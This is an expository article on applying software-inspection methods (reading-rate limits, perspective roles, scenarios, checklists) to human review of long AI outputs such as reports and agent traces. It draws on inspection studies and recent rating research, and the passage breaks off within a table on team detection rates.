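# Roles, reading rates and rubrics for human review of long AI outputs

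## How inspections work and how long AI outputs are rated

A formal inspection is a review in which several people read a document under fixed rules to find its defects. Software engineers have inspected code this way since the 1970s, as well as requirements, test plans and user manuals. Organisations that use large language models now have a comparable job, because the models produce research reports, legal memos and code changes that run to many pages. They also produce agent traces, which record the steps, tool calls and results of a model working on a task. The raters who judge these outputs mostly follow a different tradition, in which a reader scores a text or picks the better of two. Whether the engineers' rules would help raters is an open question.

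### One inspection from start to finish

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes inspections as IBM practised them. Each involves about four people: the program's designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The paper includes sample records from the inspection of a program called CHECKER, which handles dates and people's names.

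Each team member first reads the material alone. NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013) provides a log for this stage. The reader records the location of every suspected defect, describes it, marks it as major, minor or an open issue, and enters the hours spent. The reader marks typing errors in red on the document instead of logging them. The moderator receives the logs at least four business hours before the team meets. If a log shows too few hours or suspiciously few defects, the moderator contacts the reader and may postpone the meeting.

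At the meeting, one member paraphrases the text piece by piece while the others raise what they have found, and the moderator merges the findings into a single list. Discussion of a point stops as soon as the team recognises an error, because the author repairs it later. The list for CHECKER includes the wrong characters of a date copied into the year field, a check on names that runs one time too few, a redundant test for a space, and a design that doesn't allow for a period in a last name. Each entry has a type, a severity, and a note of whether something is missing, wrong or extra.

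The author then corrects every item and the moderator verifies the corrections. If more than five percent of the material has changed, the whole team inspects all the material again. The summary form for CHECKER lists 9.0 person-hours of preparation, 8.8 in the meeting, 8.0 of rework and 1.5 of follow-up.

Many variants followed. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) identify three steps they share: individual reading, collection of errors, and repair. They also report that Fagan treated preparation mainly as study and expected reviewers to find most errors in the meeting, whereas several later studies found that reviewers caught most of them while reading alone. This is useful for reviewing AI outputs, since raters often work alone and meetings are hard to arrange.

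In Fagan's best-known case, an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, design and code inspections found 82% of all the errors known after six months of use. That total excludes errors nobody noticed, so the true share may well be lower. Porter and colleagues accept that inspections find defects but think their advocates overstate the benefits and understate the costs. In their example, one release of a large AT&T telephone switch needed roughly 1,500 inspections, which by their estimate lengthened the development cycle from 60 weeks to 70.

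The only aim of an inspection is to find defects. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) reports that in experiments at IBM, adding even one more objective markedly reduced the number of defects a team found, though it gives no figures. If the effect is real, it matters for raters, who often have to find faults, weigh them, and reach a verdict in a single sitting.

### Four rules that inspectors follow

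A reading-rate limit caps how much text a person covers per unit of time. The idea goes back to Fagan, who gave planning rates of 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, with sessions of no more than two hours. His figures were for operating-system software, and the insurance company's team went four to six times faster, so a sensible limit depends heavily on the material. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, list page rate, team size and meeting length as three settings that an inspection planner controls directly. Some organisations also enforce the limit at the end of the inspection. The unsigned template in StickyMinds' *Generic Entry and Exit Criteria for Inspection* lets a document pass only if the average checking rate was within 20% of the known optimum, and warns that this condition is dangerous to waive.

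A perspective role is an instruction to read as one kind of user of the document, with that user's purpose. Fagan already wanted team members to take the viewpoint of designer, coder or tester. In the 1990s, Basili, Green and colleagues turned this into a reading technique for requirements documents in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, and their results favoured it for teams. One person reads as the tester who will check the finished system, another as the developer who will build it, and a third as its eventual user. Each view is narrow, but together they are meant to cover the document.

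A scenario is a written procedure that makes the reader do something with the text. The version used here also comes from Basili and colleagues. Their tester has to write a test for every requirement and, while doing so, answer five questions, including whether all the information needed for the test is there and whether a different requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result. A reader who skims cannot produce the tests. An earlier form of the idea is the active design reviews of Parnas and Weiss, described by Porter and colleagues, in which designers hand out questions that only careful study can answer and sometimes ask the reviewer to write a piece of program from the design.

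Basili and colleagues always combine a role with a scenario, but either is easy to use without the other. A rater can read a memo "as the client" without following a procedure, or recompute every total in a report without taking a role.

The capped checklist is a list of questions about typical defects, with a limit on their number. Fagan gave inspectors checklists of clues, and Tom Gilb, whose variant Porter and colleagues also review, based the individual reading on them. Fagan's sample checklist has 19 questions for logic errors in a design alone. Nobody can keep that many in mind while reading, let alone several such lists, which is a reason to cap the number.

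### How people rate model outputs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, sort the standard forms of judging model outputs by how many outputs the judge sees. With one output, the judge gives it a score or a label. With two, the judge makes a pairwise comparison, saying which is better without scoring each separately. With more, the judge ranks them.

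Scores usually need a rubric, a set of criteria that each have their own scoring rule. For a legal memo, raters might score whether every cited case exists as yes or no, and the clarity of the advice from one to five. Raters can also mark spans by highlighting each faulty passage and attaching a label such as "unsupported claim". Span marking is the form of rating closest to an inspector's log because it records where each fault is.

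Developers use the results in three ways. In training, they commonly use people's choices between outputs to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and steers the first one towards it. In benchmarks, they use average ratings to rank systems. The third and newer use is to check automatic judges. Many evaluators now let a language model do the judging, and they need human ratings to find out whether they can trust it. Chen and colleagues built a test of this kind from 1,944 judging tasks with expert reference judgments. Without a rubric or reference material, GPT-5.2 matched the experts in 46% of cases on average and GLM-5.1 in 61%. Stronger models have appeared since, but a reliable test of whether they judge better also requires careful human ratings.

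Length makes all of this harder. The outputs in that test average about 9,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with averages of 94 to 446 in seven earlier test sets for automatic judges. Chen and colleagues stress that with a long text, raters must also judge whether the whole is well organised, whether its sections are consistent with one another, and whether it treats each subtopic in enough depth. A rater who reads pages 3 and 19 carefully will still miss a contradiction between them if they have forgotten page 3 by the time they reach page 19. Pairwise comparison is convenient for short answers, but it doubles the amount of text to read.

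Labour costs show how tight budgets for human review can be. For one part of the test, Chen and colleagues had experts annotate 640 research reports, averaging about 10,000 tokens each, for about $2,260 in total, or roughly $3.50 a report. Reading a text of that length at an ordinary pace takes about half an hour, not counting any time spent checking sources. The 27 person-hours that went into CHECKER reflect a very different budget.

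### What researchers report about their raters

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the best picture of current practice in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started with 9,172 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword filters and a majority vote of three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that study long free-form text and have people evaluate it. They drew 356 of the 2024 and 2025 papers in that set to read by hand, and 284 qualified. Five trained readers then answered 37 questions about each paper, or about its first human evaluation if it had several. Twenty of the questions formed a core list of things a paper ought to report.

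| Item | Share of the 284 papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | about 30% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Filtering of unreliable ratings | 6% |

Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. The median sample was 170 outputs, and no paper calculated in advance how many outputs it needed. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the twenty core items. Yes-or-no questions were the most common form of judgment at 26%, followed by pairwise comparisons and verbally labelled scales at 22% each and plain numeric scales at 21%; a paper could use more than one form. The list of forms has no separate entry for marked spans.

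If anything, these figures make the field look better than it is, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however thin. But a paper may omit something its authors did, so the share that had a quality procedure could be higher than the 22% that reported one. Agreement between readers was decent, with the three junior readers matching the two senior ones 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but this was measured on only five papers. The survey leaves out code generation and translation, and it offers no direct evidence on code changes or agent traces. Academic papers may also be a poor guide to practice inside companies.

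None of the survey's 37 questions covers how long raters spent reading, which is the first thing an inspection moderator checks, or which rater judged which criterion. The closest question is about how many people judged each item. The survey therefore can't show whether evaluators limit reading speed or divide the criteria among raters, and some may do both. Mei and colleagues compiled the questions carefully from the literature on reproducible research and earlier critiques of human evaluation, yet they included neither topic.

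Human evaluation is becoming less common. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, the counts imply that the share of papers on long-form text that included it fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand also used a language model as a judge.

### Where the two settings differ

An inspection produces a list of faults and a corrected document, while a rating often produces a number or a winner. If two research reports share the same false claim, a pairwise comparison can pick the better report even if nobody notices the claim, and an editor can't work out what to correct from an accuracy score of three out of five. Inspections and ratings also handle disagreement differently. In an inspection, a defect that only one reader spots goes on the list if the team accepts it as real. Among the evaluations that explain how they settle disagreements,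 majority vote is the most common method, so the other raters outvote anyone who alone notices a defect.

Some practitioners, however, use inspection more to measure a document's quality than to correct it. Modern Analyst's *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice* recommends checking quality so that someone can make an informed decision about the document, and treats this as a separate goal from finding and correcting defects. Similarly, a document passes under the StickyMinds template if it has an estimated 0.3 or fewer major defects left per page. A team that has to accept or reject model outputs in bulk could work this way.

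Inspectors also check a document against written criteria. Fagan later defined a defect as a failure to meet the exit criteria of the step that produced the document, and IBM had to write such criteria before inspections could work. A model's report often starts from a two-line request. The rubric then has to serve as the specification, and where it is vague, two raters can disagree about whether something is a defect.

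A programmer whose work is inspected learns which errors to avoid, which Fagan considered one of the main benefits of inspection. A model normally doesn't learn from a correction unless someone feeds it back into training. It can rewrite the whole document in a minute, but the new version may contain new errors in sections that raters had already cleared. Under Fagan's five percent rule, a regenerated report would need a full second inspection.

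The last difference is that model prose is fluent throughout, whereas human authors tend to leave clumsy sentences, inconsistent terms or missing references where they were tired or out of their depth. NASA's moderators rely partly on such signs when they send a document back before inspection because it fails a spelling check or the code does not compile. A court ruling invented by a model can have the same assured tone and tidy citation as a real one, so a rater who slows down only where the writing looks careless will slow down in the wrong places. The experiment by Basili and colleagues used specifications with planted errors, for systems such as a bank teller machine and a parking garage, and included no fluent machine-written text. Its results may still apply to model outputs, but a reader's sense of where to look is the least likely to carry over.

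## Dividing the output and setting a reading rate

Faults in fluent text are hard to spot at a glance, so someone has to decide before a review starts how much text each rater gets and how long to spend on it. In an inspection, this is the moderator's job. NASA's handbook has the moderator compare the document's size with the guidelines for its type during planning. Under NASA's inspection standard from the same year (NASA, 2013), the team should be able to cover the chosen amount in about two hours without exceeding a maximum rate, and a longer document is inspected in parts. An organiser of ratings can likewise multiply the reading rate by the session length to get the size of a portion, but first has to choose what kind of piece to hand out.

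### Sections, claims and agent steps

The obvious way to divide a research report or a legal memo is by section. A section usually contains both an argument and its evidence, so a rater can judge whether the conclusion follows and whether the facts are right. The rater also needs the original request, the summary and any definitions from earlier sections. Without this context, the rater will report things as missing that the model supplied earlier.

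Reviewers can also divide an output into much smaller pieces, such as single claims. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared judgments of whole texts with judgments of single clauses, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Raters either gave each summary one score for faithfulness, meaning how well the source supports it, or marked each clause as supported or unsupported, with the share of supported clauses as the score. Judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters of the same summary, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

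Part of that drop probably occurs because an average of many yes-or-no answers tends to vary less than one overall impression. Two raters can also reach the same score by objecting to different clauses, so closer scores don't prove that they found the same errors. The summaries, though considered long in 2023, averaged little more than 200 words.

Raters can read a whole section and still judge it claim by claim, and timings from a second experiment support this. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses to make them false, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, and asked raters which were faithful to the source. Raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, but 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary, when they were still getting to know the material. Highlighting the relevant source sentences made the start quicker, but accuracy stayed at 92 to 93%. If an organiser splits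 the claims in one report among twenty people, all twenty have to get to know the material first. It takes less time overall to give one person a section and ask for a verdict on every claim in it.

For agent traces, the smallest useful piece is a step, such as a search, a tool call or a message to another model. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj et al., 2026) gives an example in which a coordinating model passed parts of a trivia question to two other models. The first returned Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching and Marlon Brando after four more, and neither name was useful. The second found Bill McCutcheon. When it was asked whether McCutcheon was an actor, its reasoning described him as a software engineer, but it answered yes. The final answer was correct, so a rater who looked only at the outcome would have passed the run.

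Huang and colleagues' software turns a trace into a nested list of steps and keeps the question and final answer on screen while the rater scrolls. If a step contains smaller steps, raters label only the smaller ones, so nobody judges the same work twice. The tests showed that the software divides traces correctly and that two models mostly agree on the labels, but they did not measure whether human raters find more errors this way. The 40 test runs contained only about six units each, while a long coding task can have hundreds of steps. An organiser would have to group those steps by subtask for a rater to see what the agent was trying to do.

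### Recommended rates and a worked example

NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) recommends starting with at most 15 pages an hour for plans and software requirements, 20 for designs and test documents, and 10 for source code, not counting title pages and tables of contents. These rates cover only the meeting, so each page takes longer once preparation is included. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, now lists the standard as inactive, so its figures are more a record of experience than a current requirement.

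*Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives figures for code close to Fagan's, with 90 to 125 statements an hour in the meeting. It estimates that inspecting 500 statements takes up to 40 person-hours, about what a team of four would need at those speeds.

NASA warns in its standard that teams find far fewer defects when they read faster, but the evidence is largely correlational. In the records that Shull and Seaman analysed, nobody had assigned reading rates at random. Teams found an average of 13.8 defects in the 138 inspections within the recommended page rate and 6.5 in the 489 outside it. The difference disappeared among inspections from 1995 onwards (4.4 against 4.1), although NASA cites a later analysis in which it returns.

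The type of text also matters. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and reports a significantly higher density of defects in requirements than in later documents. A research report resembles a requirements document more than code, at least in being prose, so an organiser might start from the rate for requirements and adjust it after a pilot.

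Tom Gilb's version of inspection is much slower. In Methods & Tools, a software magazine, he defines a "logical" page as 300 words, not counting commentary, and has colleagues spend about 15 minutes checking one. The table applies this and other reading rates to a 9,000-word report, or 30 logical pages.

| Pace | Words per hour | Time for 9,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading at 240 words a minute | 14,400 | 38 minutes |
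| NASA's maximum for requirements, 15 pages an hour | 4,500 | 2 hours |
| Gilb's check of a sample page, 15 minutes a page | 1,200 | 7.5 hours |
| Clause by clause, at 41 seconds a clause | about 870 | about 10 hours |
| One logical page an hour | 300 | 30 hours |

The first and last rows are assumed rates that set the ends of the range. The first, 240 words a minute, is a plausible speed for silent reading, and the last, 300 words an hour, is a very strict inspection. The NASA row is based on an assumed 300 words to a page, and the clause row on an assumed ten words to a clause. At $20 an hour, the top of the range that Krishna and colleagues paid, one reading costs $12.50 at the fastest pace and $600 at the slowest.

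Few organisations will pay $600 to have one person read one report. It isn't clear that they should, because the inspections that kept to NASA's recommended page rate found more defects in total but fewer per hour of work. Shull and Seaman doubt that any single set of limits can give both the most thorough and the most efficient inspection.

### Three ways to save time

Reviewers can read just a sample. Modern Analyst recommends one to three pages, however long the document is. The SPA Conference's *Agile Specification Quality Control*, a 75-minute training session, shows how to use the result. Participants check the text for 20 minutes and report how many major defects they found. The leader then estimates the number of defects per 300 words, how many the team missed, and how many would remain if the author corrected only the ones found. These estimates are enough to decide whether to accept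 the document, repair it or have it rewritten.

Sampling works well when faults are common. Gilb reports that each person usually finds between 3 and 23 major defects on a page of requirements. But a good model's report might contain only three serious errors in 30 pages. If they are on different pages, a random sample of three pages will miss all of them 72% of the time. A contradiction between two pages is even harder to catch, because both pages have to be in the sample, and the chance of that is below 1%.

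Krishna and colleagues tried sampling clauses. They kept a random half of the judgments on each summary and compared the resulting scores with those from all the judgments. The two sets of scores ranked the summaries similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40%. They warn that the method may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, which matters more now than in 2023, when summaries had many errors. They gave each rater a different random half, which worked better than giving everyone the same one. With three raters, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them reads a given clause.

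Another option is to split the text. Six raters who each read 1,500 words at Gilb's pace finish in 75 minutes. The total is still 7.5 hours of work, so splitting shortens the wait but doesn't save money. Each passage also has only one reader, so nobody else can catch what that reader misses.

Contradictions are again the most serious errors that raters miss. Suppose the summary of a market report gives a growth rate of 4%, and a table 20 pages later implies 7%. Each passage looks fine on its own, and the two raters who read them never compare notes. Letting neighbouring portions overlap by a page doesn't help, because the passages are too far apart. It is better to have one more person read the whole report at an ordinary pace, looking only for inconsistencies, which adds 38 minutes to the 7.5 hours. Alternatively, each rater can list the figures, dates, definitions and conclusions in their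 portion, and someone can compare the lists.

The last option is to read everything but slow down only for risky passages. If statistics, citations and recommendations make up a fifth of the report, those 1,800 words take 90 minutes at Gilb's pace. The other 7,200 take 30 minutes at an ordinary pace, for a total of two hours. Because one person reads the whole text, they have a chance of noticing a contradiction, though a smaller one if they read either of the conflicting statements quickly.

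This option also depends on someone knowing which passages are risky. Raters shouldn't choose them by feel, because model prose is fluent even where it is wrong. It is safer to list the types of passage in advance: every number, every citation and every statement about what the law requires. Even then, raters will tend to miss errors in passages that looked harmless to whoever wrote the list, such as a background paragraph that misdescribes how a market works. They will also miss omissions, because when a section is missing there is no passage to read slowly.

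### How raters read when nobody sets the pace

The most detailed record of how raters read comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset called PreferRead. The researchers recruited 300 people online and gave each person ten pairs of chatbot responses, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs for helpfulness. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. The software logged how long the mouse stayed on each word, and the researchers counted a word as read if the mouse stayed there for at least 160 milliseconds.

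On average, participants covered about 55% of the words in the responses. Missing the other 45% isn't necessarily a problem, since people normally skip over words like "a" and "the". Where they skipped words is more worrying, because they skipped few at the start of a response and more and more towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. Many seem to have made up their minds before they finished reading.

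Raters who agreed with each other read slightly faster than those who disagreed, at about 190 words a minute (315 milliseconds per word) against 178 (338 milliseconds per word). Both groups covered almost the same share of the text, 58% and 57%. Going back to a passage was more common among raters who agreed, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

These results are weak evidence against a rate limit for long reports, even though the slower readers agreed less and reading more of the text made no difference. The two responses in a pair averaged 272 words together, and the researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items. A 9,000-word report is 33 times as long, and people tire and forget over that length in ways that short chats don't test. The study also measured agreement, not errors found. Two raters who both stop halfway through may agree,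 but both will miss a false claim in the last paragraph.

The participants also read at their own pace. Difficult pairs make people read more slowly and disagree more, which alone could explain the difference. The study therefore doesn't support a rate limit either. Testing one would require assigning raters different reading speeds and counting how many seeded errors they find.

A later study of longer texts shows how widely raters differ in speed. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories, each roughly 500 words long, and answered six questions about every pair. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest reader to 418 for the slowest. Given the average length of the stories, those readers must have read at least about 590 and 150 words a minute, respectively,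 because the times also include answering the questions.

The researchers kept the fastest reader's judgments, explaining that this person was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady, and that leaving the judgments out changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points. This is a reasonable check that one person didn't distort the average, but it is little evidence of how carefully that person read. The seven readers agreed barely more often than chance, so removing any of them was unlikely to change much. The reader's speed may not matter for a question of taste, but 590 words a minute would be hard to defend if the task had been to find a wrong date in the second story.

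### Setting a minimum time and making it hold

A maximum reading rate of 15 pages an hour gives each page at least four minutes. NASA limits sessions to two hours, but if pages remain, the moderator schedules another meeting instead of hurrying through them.

Rating projects usually set a maximum time per item rather than a minimum, if they set either. The story study mentions a ten-minute cap on its timer but doesn't explain whether the cap stopped raters or only flagged slow ones. A flat fee also encourages raters to work quickly. Each of the seven readers received $100 for all 60 pairs, or about $46 an hour for the fastest and $14 for the slowest, not counting training. Nobody told them to rush, but every extra minute lowered their hourly pay. Krishna and colleagues avoided this by paying their freelancers for the hours they worked, even when the work ran over the estimate by up to an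 hour. An organiser who wants raters to keep to a minimum time should probably start by paying them for the time they take.

The simplest way to enforce a minimum reading time is a timer that keeps the submit button locked. At NASA's pace for requirements, the button would stay locked for 20 minutes on a 1,500-word section. A rater can get around the timer by opening the section and doing something else. Recording mouse movements and scrolling makes this harder, though a rater can still scroll now and then without reading.

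A rater who takes a long time isn't necessarily being careful. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), fifteen raters scored chatbot answers and had to justify each score, taking about two and a half minutes per answer on average. In about 8% of cases, two raters differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. These disagreements often involved either a run of identical scores given very quickly or a rating that took more than 1,000 seconds, which the researchers thought might reflect lost concentration. It makes sense to flag both very fast and very slow ratings and talk to the rater before discarding any.

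Staged display shows one section at a time and releases the next after a set interval. This prevents raters from spending 18 of the 20 minutes on the opening and skimming the rest, as we would expect if they read reports the way people read chatbot responses. Earlier sections should stay open so that raters can go back to check a suspected contradiction. In PreferRead, people returned to an earlier part of the text in about half of cases. Raters can still get round staged display by waiting for each section to appear and clicking through.

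De Langis and colleagues suggest asking about late passages to test whether the rater reached the end. A question such as "Which country does the last case study cover?" is weak because a rater can answer it with a keyword search. Krishna and colleagues found that nearly all the raters they asked used keyword searches, for good reasons. A better question is whether the total in the conclusion matches the table near the beginning, which takes at least two passages to answer. The questions should also change from one report to the next, since raters who know each other may share answers.

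Organisers can also compare each person's minutes with the number of words in each item, across many items. NASA similarly expects the hours that inspectors record to correlate with the amount of material they reviewed. Someone who takes six minutes over 2,000 words and six minutes over 9,000 is almost certainly skimming the longer texts. The check catches people whose average looks normal, and it takes no extra work to collect the data if the rating software already logs times.

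A rater can get around all of these measures by pasting the section into a chatbot, copying its answers to the questions and waiting for the timer to run out. The log will then record the full 20 minutes and a correct answer to every question, just as it would for someone who read the section carefully.

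## Assigning raters to different roles

Time limits don't control what raters look for. Three people who read a report with the same instructions will tend to notice the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones. Software engineers tried to spread readers' attention by giving each one a role with a different perspective. Organisations that rate model outputs also divide the work, but usually by other criteria.

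### How perspective-based reading works

The organiser starts by listing the people who will use the document. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) explain how to turn each user into a role in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*. The organiser works out which information the user needs most, if necessary by interviewing someone who does the job, and then writes a short guide for the reader. The guide describes what the user cares about, gives instructions for extracting the information, and ends with a few questions to answer from it.

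Each reader then makes something that a person in their role would need. For requirements documents, Basili and colleagues had the tester write tests, the developer outline a design and the user draft a manual. If the document describes a cash machine, the person drafting the manual might find nothing about what happens when the machine runs out of notes. They can't write that part of the manual, so they log a defect. The person outlining the design might miss that gap but notice that two requirements call for incompatible messages to the bank. The readers work separately, and someone combines their lists of defects afterwards.

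Some of the less experienced people in the experiment by Basili and colleagues welcomed the narrow focus. One said, "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!"

### Evidence from software inspections

Basili and colleagues tested the method on developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 12 people in a pilot in 1994 and 14 in the main run in 1995. Everyone reviewed two documents in their usual way, then learned one of the three roles and reviewed two more. The researchers then grouped the individual results into every possible team of three, though the teams never met, and counted a seeded error as found if at least one member had found it. In the main run, teams with one reader in each role found 62.4% of the errors in general documents, against 48.2% for teams reading as usual. For NASA's own flight software, the figures were 85.3% and 79.3%. The differences in the pilot were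 smaller and not significant at the 5% level.

Because everyone used their usual method first, practice could account for part of the gain. In the main run, individuals also found more of the errors in the general documents with a role (32.1%) than without one (24.6%), which the researchers hadn't expected. Narrow roles should help a team find a wider range of defects, but there is no obvious reason why they should help each member find more defects overall. Perhaps people read more carefully when they had to write a test or a manual.

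Laitenberger and colleagues compared roles with a checklist at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment. This is a harder test than comparing roles with people's usual way of reviewing. Sixty professional developers took part, in three runs of 20. Each inspected one piece of code with a list of 27 questions and another in the role of either code analyst or tester, and half used the role first. The code analyst described what each function did and compared this with the specification. The tester devised test cases and worked through them by hand.

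In all three runs, teams of two with one person in each role found more defects than the same teams did with the checklist. The differences were roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, although the 9-point difference is statistically weak (p = 0.10). Readers took longer in their roles in two of the three runs, but the whole inspection took less effort per defect in every run. This is the best evidence for roles. However, people in roles had to produce written work, while those with the checklist only had to answer questions, so the written work could explain the difference.

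Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, gave every reader both a role and a task, and tested whether readers in different roles found different defects. Thirty master's students at Lund University in Sweden, ten in each role, read one of the two general documents from the NASA experiment. Readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in which defects they found, how many, or how quickly. Of the 48 defects found in the two documents, 20 were found by readers in all three roles, and only 8 by readers in just one role. If this is typical, three people in the tester role would do about as well as a mixed team.

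Thirty students is a small sample, so Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to see how large a difference between roles their test could detect. The test reliably detected a difference when readers' probability of finding their own role's type of defect was more than 0.3 higher than their probability of finding other types. But the simulation assumed ten readers per role for each document, and the experiment had five, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the roles.

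*An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, by Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, describes an experiment at Osaka University in which 38 students in roles found 69% of the seeded errors in software design diagrams, and 21 students with a checklist found 70%. The students in roles received only the diagrams relevant to their role, and the 69% seems to refer to the errors in those diagrams, so the similar percentages don't mean that each student found a similar number of errors. If we divide the average reading time by the average time per defect, each student in a role found about five errors and each student with a checklist about ten.

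Teams of three with checklists also beat the teams with roles in every comparison that reached statistical significance. The main lesson is that everyone should get the whole document, because people can't find defects in diagrams they don't see.

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments and found no clear benefit. On requirements documents, teams with roles did better than teams that read without guidance, but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, which is a reason for some caution about the NASA and Bosch results, since Laitenberger worked on both experiments and helped develop the method. Roles are unlikely to improve much on a decent checklist.

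### Three kinds of specialisation in AI rating

People who rate model outputs can specialise in at least three ways. They can specialise by expertise, so that a lawyer rates a legal memo. They can specialise by criterion, with different people rating different rubric items, such as grammar or evidence. They can also specialise by standpoint, as engineers do, with each person reading on behalf of one user.

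Raters can be assigned to roles for their expertise or for their standpoint. When a chatbot gives medical advice, a doctor has the expertise to judge whether it is correct, while a patient has the right standpoint to judge whether they could follow it at home. If the doctor scores only correctness and the patient scores only clarity, the project has also divided the criteria between them.

The clearest case of specialisation by expertise and criterion is POLLUX, a test of how well language models write in Russian. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, set up ten expert panels and a panel of crowd workers. Five of the expert panels covered styles of writing (literature, science, journalism, official texts and conversation), and the other five covered editing, translation, programming, science and mathematics problems, and information search. The experts wrote the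 2,100 prompts and helped to draw up 66 criteria, of which about 16 applied to an average answer. The type of criterion determined who scored it.

| Type of criterion | Who scored it | Raters per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to a style of writing | The panel for that style | 2 |
| Specific to a task, such as translation | The panel responsible for the task | 2 |
| General quality of the text | Editors and crowd workers | 3 |
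| Subjective impression | Crowd workers and an expert panel | 3 |
| Critical violation | Crowd workers and an expert panel | 5 |

Raters scored most criteria as 0, 1 or 2 and had to write a reason for every score. This took an average of 3.1 minutes per criterion, or 50 minutes to apply all the criteria to an answer once. The whole project covered 11,500 answers from seven models, took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000. Several people scored each criterion, so each answer took roughly two hours and cost about $23, which makes full specialisation with overlapping raters expensive.

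Experts were also hard to find, and the panels were so small that Martynov and colleagues could put only two raters on the specialised criteria. The two raters disagreed in 15,300 cases, almost a tenth of the final total. With no third rater to decide, the researchers averaged the two scores. They report that excluding these cases does not change the ranking of the models.

POLLUX had no control group of unspecialised raters who scored everything, so we don't know how much the panels improved the ratings. A partial comparison should be possible for the critical and subjective criteria, since both experts and crowd workers scored them. Scores on any two criteria correlated at 0.13 at most, which suggests that raters weren't just repeating one overall impression under 16 headings. Dividing the criteria among several people may have helped prevent that. But careless ratings also correlate weakly,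 so low correlations don't prove that the scores were good.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares levels of expertise more directly. In the study, "near-experts" and "deep experts", whose knowledge matched the topic more closely, judged long research answers. In one comparison, deep experts agreed with a model's judgments 54.7% of the time and near-experts 43.3%. The researchers then asked people to reconsider cases where the model had disagreed with them about whether an answer was relevant. Both groups insisted on their own judgment in 15 to 17% of cases, but near-experts switched to the model's judgment significantly more often, while deep experts tended to treat the difference as subjective.

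These figures suggest that people who know less about a subject are easier for a model to sway, which matters if raters see automatic scores or critiques while they work. The figures don't establish which group judged better, because a rater can agree with a model and still be wrong.

Organisers can also divide the criteria between people and software. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), annotators of research reports start with retrieved evidence and preliminary scores for some qualities, and correct the scores where necessary. They judge readability without this help because the organisers consider it subjective. For one set of research reports, Chen and colleagues had two people with relevant backgrounds each score every report on logical structure, presentation and bias, without dividing the criteria.

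None of these projects asks raters to take different standpoints. An expert on the POLLUX panel for official texts scores a business letter as a specialist in that kind of writing, without having to imagine answering it. The engineers' experiments are therefore little evidence of how well POLLUX works, and POLLUX is not evidence that perspective roles would work for model outputs.

### When specialists find more than generalists

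A rater who concentrates on one kind of defect may notice fewer of the others, and a simple calculation shows when assigning roles is still worthwhile.

Suppose three generalists read the same report and each has a 0.4 probability of finding any given defect. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The team therefore finds 78% of the defects. For three raters with detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is:

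Share of defects found = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose each of the three raters has a role, and every defect belongs to exactly one role. The specialist in that role finds the defect with probability 0.7. The other two, who are looking for different things, each find it with probability 0.2. The table shows the result, along with less and more favourable cases.

| Team | Chance that all three miss a defect | Share found |
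|---|---|---|
| Three generalists at 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 78% |
| Specialist at 0.7, colleagues at 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 81% |
| Specialist at 0.7, colleagues at 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 76% |
| Specialist at 0.7, colleagues still at 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 89% |
| "Specialist" at only 0.4, colleagues at 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 62% |
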